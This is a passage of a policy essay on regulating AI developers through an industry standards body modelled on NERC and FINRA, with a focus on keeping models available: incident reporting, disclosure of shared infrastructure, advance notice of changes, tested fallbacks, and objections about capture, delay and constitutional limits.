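Christopher Covino recommended NERC's structure for AI in a 2024 article for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. He objected that US policy was moving towards duties for companies that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals, but not for those that develop it. His example was the CrowdStrike software update that led Delta to cancel flights that year. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, whereas he expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences. His argument is about continuity of service as much as safety, so it comes closer than the other proposals to addressing the risk of many applications depending on a few models.

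In April 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a body that borrows mainly from finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The reasoning resembles the 1990s case for binding grid standards. Thomas argues that the rules have to bind every company because one that spends more on safety than its rivals releases its models later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in keeping one "if competitors are blazing ahead".

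*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea spread. In June, Google published a framework for federal AI regulation that adopted FINRA's structure. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body of this kind and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal at the end of July.

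Thomas sets out the most detailed design. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Members would elect some of the governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A fee on companies that sell computing power would pay for the staff, because good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and auditors would examine how developers train and monitor them.

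Under this design, the federal supervisor could order the industry body to propose a rule on a specific subject, as FERC can. Like the SEC, it could change the body's rules, and it could impose its own if the body missed a deadline or responded inadequately. This would remove the weakness that slowed grid standards, because companies couldn't delay a rule indefinitely by voting against it.

However, the body's purposes do not include keeping models available. In April, Thomas listed its targets as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and threats from AI systems acting autonomously. A developer could pass every test for these dangers and still have no working backup for its main database.

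A body like this could even cause outages, because it or its supervisor could suspend a model that companies depend on, as the Commerce Department in effect did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A law that allows suspensions could require a transition period for existing customers unless the danger is immediate.

### What a reliability standard for models could contain

FERC's 2006 guidance is a useful test for any proposed standard. A standard should have a specific reliability goal and a technically sound way to reach it, state clearly who has to do what, and include a clear measure of compliance. "Models must not get worse" would fail because nobody could agree on how to measure it. The requirements below could pass, though their numbers are only illustrative.

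| Requirement | A version that an auditor could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with causes | Within 30 days of any disruption longer than 30 minutes, the provider reports the start and end times, the share of calls affected, the cause and any supplier involved | Declines in quality that the provider hasn't noticed |
| Disclosure of shared facilities | Every quarter, the provider lists the data centres, power lines and networks that each model depends on | Weaknesses that models share through their training |
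| Notice before changes | Customers get 14 days' notice of a deliberate change, and the old version stays available for 60 days | Accidental bugs, urgent security fixes and government orders |
| Tested fallbacks | Once a year, the provider switches off each critical component in turn, and customers with critical services run them on a backup | Failures that also disable the backup |

Incident reports would probably bring the most benefit for the least money. Providers' status reports rarely give a cause. With complete reports, a bank could see which providers tend to fail together and choose its backup accordingly.

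Companies may report less honestly if every report can lead to a fine. NERC has run into this problem, and in 2024 it planned to give companies a period after some new standards take effect when they could discuss their difficulties without fear of penalties. An AI standard could penalize companies for late or false reports but not for the outage itself.

Lists of shared facilities are more sensitive, because they would also help an attacker. The standards body could keep them confidential and tell customers only whether two models share a facility. A bank that used Claude and was considering Grok as its backup would learn whether both depended on the same site, but not where it is. FERC makes a similar exception to its rules on openness when publishing details of a violation could endanger the grid.

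Advance notice would have helped with two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic made those two deliberately, so customers could have tested them first and kept the old version while they objected. The third was a bug, so Anthropic could not have announced it beforehand.

The requirement for tested fallbacks would run into the same limit as grid standards. US law doesn't allow a reliability standard to require new power plants or transmission lines. A standard can require companies to find weaknesses and plan how to correct them, but the companies choose the remedy. An AI law with the same limit could make OpenAI prove that it can lose one copy of a database without an outage, but couldn't make it buy enough chips to serve Anthropic's customers in an emergency. Customers would have to pay for that capacity through their own contracts.

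The standard would also need a different membership rule from the one in Thomas's design. Like the EU AI Act, his design uses a computation threshold, which doesn't measure how many hospitals rely on a model. NERC registers companies by what they do, such as owning power plants or operating lines, and uses size thresholds to leave out most small ones. It can still register a small company that is material to the grid's reliability. FERC has also had NERC register many smaller solar and wind plants, because together they can cause trouble by reacting to the same fault. The AI equivalent would be to register model developers, hosting companies and gateways according to how many critical services depend on them.

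Customers would also need a say. They have a few votes at NERC, but Thomas's board reserves no seats for them. FINRA counts people as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member. An AI body that copied this rule might exclude an executive from a bank that spends heavily on Claude, even though that executive would know better than most people what an outage costs.

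### Objections and replies

An AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical brokerage firm, so capture is an obvious worry. Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. A dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000. His main safeguard is the independent majority on the board, but he would require most industry governors to support each independent governor's appointment, which would give the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. The supervisor's power to write its own rules looks like a better safeguard.

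NERC's slow approval process is a serious objection to copying it exactly. Providers retire models after about a year, so a safety test that took 21.7 months to approve could be obsolete before it applied to anyone. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants updates to AI tests to work the same way. Speed matters less for continuity rules, because a duty to report outages doesn't depend on how the latest model works.

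Established companies could also write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Thomas thinks this risk is fairly small because developing a leading model already costs billions of dollars. That argument is convincing for the largest developers, but a reliability standard would also cover gateways and small hosting companies, for which a yearly test of every component might be a burden. Size thresholds like NERC's would help, as long as they didn't exempt a small gateway that thousands of applications use.

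The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Constitution doesn't let Congress give coercive power to a private body without close government supervision. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA probably can't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case. But closer supervision brings back the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The SEC was originally meant to stay in the background, but Congress expanded its authority in 1975 after self-regulation fell short.

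The institute would therefore create several specialised bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks. That makes sense for testing dangerous capabilities but would work less well for shared dependence, because a regulator that dealt only with banks couldn't see that hospitals and airlines rely on the same model. The institute's other suggestion, which fits better, is to have private experts write technical standards and run tests, while a federal agency makes any decision that forces a company to disclose information or stop selling a model. For continuity, engineers from the industry could design the incident report, and the agency could require companies to file it.

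Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest to cover. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote, and would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that the body hadn't certified. Nobody can make the developer of an open-weight model comply, so the company that deploys it would have to comply instead. That company could use only models on a government register, and would have to declare that it hadn't weakened their safeguards.

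This approach could work quite well for outages, because the company that hosts an open model controls the servers and can report when they fail. It is weaker for flaws in the model itself. Chinese developers make most of the open models that US businesses pay for, and they might never tell an American regulator about a defect. But the register could record which companies use each version, so if one found a serious flaw, the regulator could warn the others the same day.
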